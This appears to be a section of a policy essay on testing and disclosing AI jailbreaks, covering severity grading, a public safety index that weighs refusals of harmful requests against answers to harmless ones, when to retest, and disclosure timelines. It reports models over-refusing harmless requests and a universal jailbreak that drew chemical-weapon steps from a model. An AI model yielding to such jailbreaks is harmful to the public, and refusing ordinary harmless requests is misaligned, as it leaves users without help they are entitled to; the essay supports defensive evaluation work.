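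Severity can't replace the success curve, because it describes only jailbreaks that someone has found. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to understate severity. They want published rubrics and, ideally, appeals to an independent expert. Gleave isn't neutral either, since his organisation, FAR.AI, finds and reports jailbreaks, but an appeal would be a check on both sides. Appeals matter most for the capability gain score, because a developer can lower it by listing too many tools as already available to attackers.

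### A public index of refusals

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to help people choose models. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether common jailbreak techniques overcome a model's refusals. Its score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

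One of the public evaluations is a version of *FORTRESS* (2025), which pairs each of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. The automated judge uses four to seven yes-or-no questions specific to each prompt. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a low average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but the highest score for refusing harmless requests.

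A model's rank on an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones depends on the weights. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. If the refusal rate makes up two thirds of a weighted average, the second model scores higher, 91.7 to 89.3, although it fails to refuse ten times as many harmful requests. If the refusal rate makes up four fifths, the first model scores higher, 93.2 to 91.0. Someone assessing misuse should therefore look at the two rates separately.

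The attack settings limit what the index can show about determined attackers. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques later, so a high score now mainly shows resistance to common ones. The score also doesn't specify an attacker budget, and two models with equal scores could differ greatly after a hundred attempts. The tests reached closed models through their developers' own endpoints, which leaves other platforms untested. Open-weight models ran locally without safety classifiers. This is realistic, but it means the index compares some models with their filters and others without.

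### When to test again

A finding that attacks succeed usually expires because the developer fixes something, but a finding that they fail can expire without any change to the model, because attackers get more capable models to attack with or somebody publishes a new method.

Outsiders may not notice when the target changes, because the model name can stay the same. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers might change in response to feedback, and it can adjust the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that they block. An evaluator should therefore ask the developer to report such changes and list in advance the events that call for a retest.

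| Event | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model version | The whole test |
| The developer patches a jailbreak or changes a filter | The attacks that succeeded, new variations of them, a random sample of the failures, and the harmless requests |
| The default reasoning level or system prompt changes | A sample in both formats, conversations first |
| The product gains a longer context window, new tools or another platform | A new test of whatever was added |
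| Somebody publishes an attack that works on this model or an equally robust one | That attack and variations of it, within days |
| A much more capable attacker model becomes available to download | The attacker model's success curve |
| Three months pass without any of these | A small replay of old attacks |

Three months is a rough choice, and a product with frequent filter updates needs a shorter interval. At two cents a call, replaying 100 single-prompt attacks costs $2. The evaluator also has to replay them once right after the original test, because many attacks that worked once fail on a second try even when the product hasn't changed. If 50 of the 100 work in that first replay and 30 work three months later, the success rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the product has probably changed.

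Retests should reuse some of the old attacks, or nobody can tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the test. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, plans to revise its classification of jailbreaks as new strategies emerge but keep it stable enough to compare results over time. An evaluator can do something similar by reporting results for old and new attacks in separate columns.

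### What to publish

MLCommons also wants fully auditable attack code, so that others can regenerate and check each test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data, where they could make later models look safer than they are. Secrecy also keeps effective attacks away from people who would use them. An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both approaches by giving the withheld attacks to a second evaluator, who reruns them and publishes whether the results match.

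The evaluator can publish most of the form immediately, since attackers gain little from a judge's error rate or a stopping rule. But an attacker who reads that a product is weakest in long conversations at low reasoning effort knows where to start, so the evaluator should withhold such details until the developer has had time to respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar rules for jailbreak reports. Prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret, but researchers could publish a high-level account of their work after a fix or after a limited period. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much closer to the proposal. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic,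 and warn other developers.

The waiting period needs a fixed end because some developers don't respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If publication were allowed only after a fix, a developer could keep a finding secret by ignoring it. A high-level announcement that leaves out the method lets customers and governments take precautions. Attackers also learn that a weakness exists, but they still have to find it.

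Developers can also warn one another privately. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's test, isn't a member, so a warning might never reach it.

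Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each developer takes to fix it. Developers could use those times in their safety cases.
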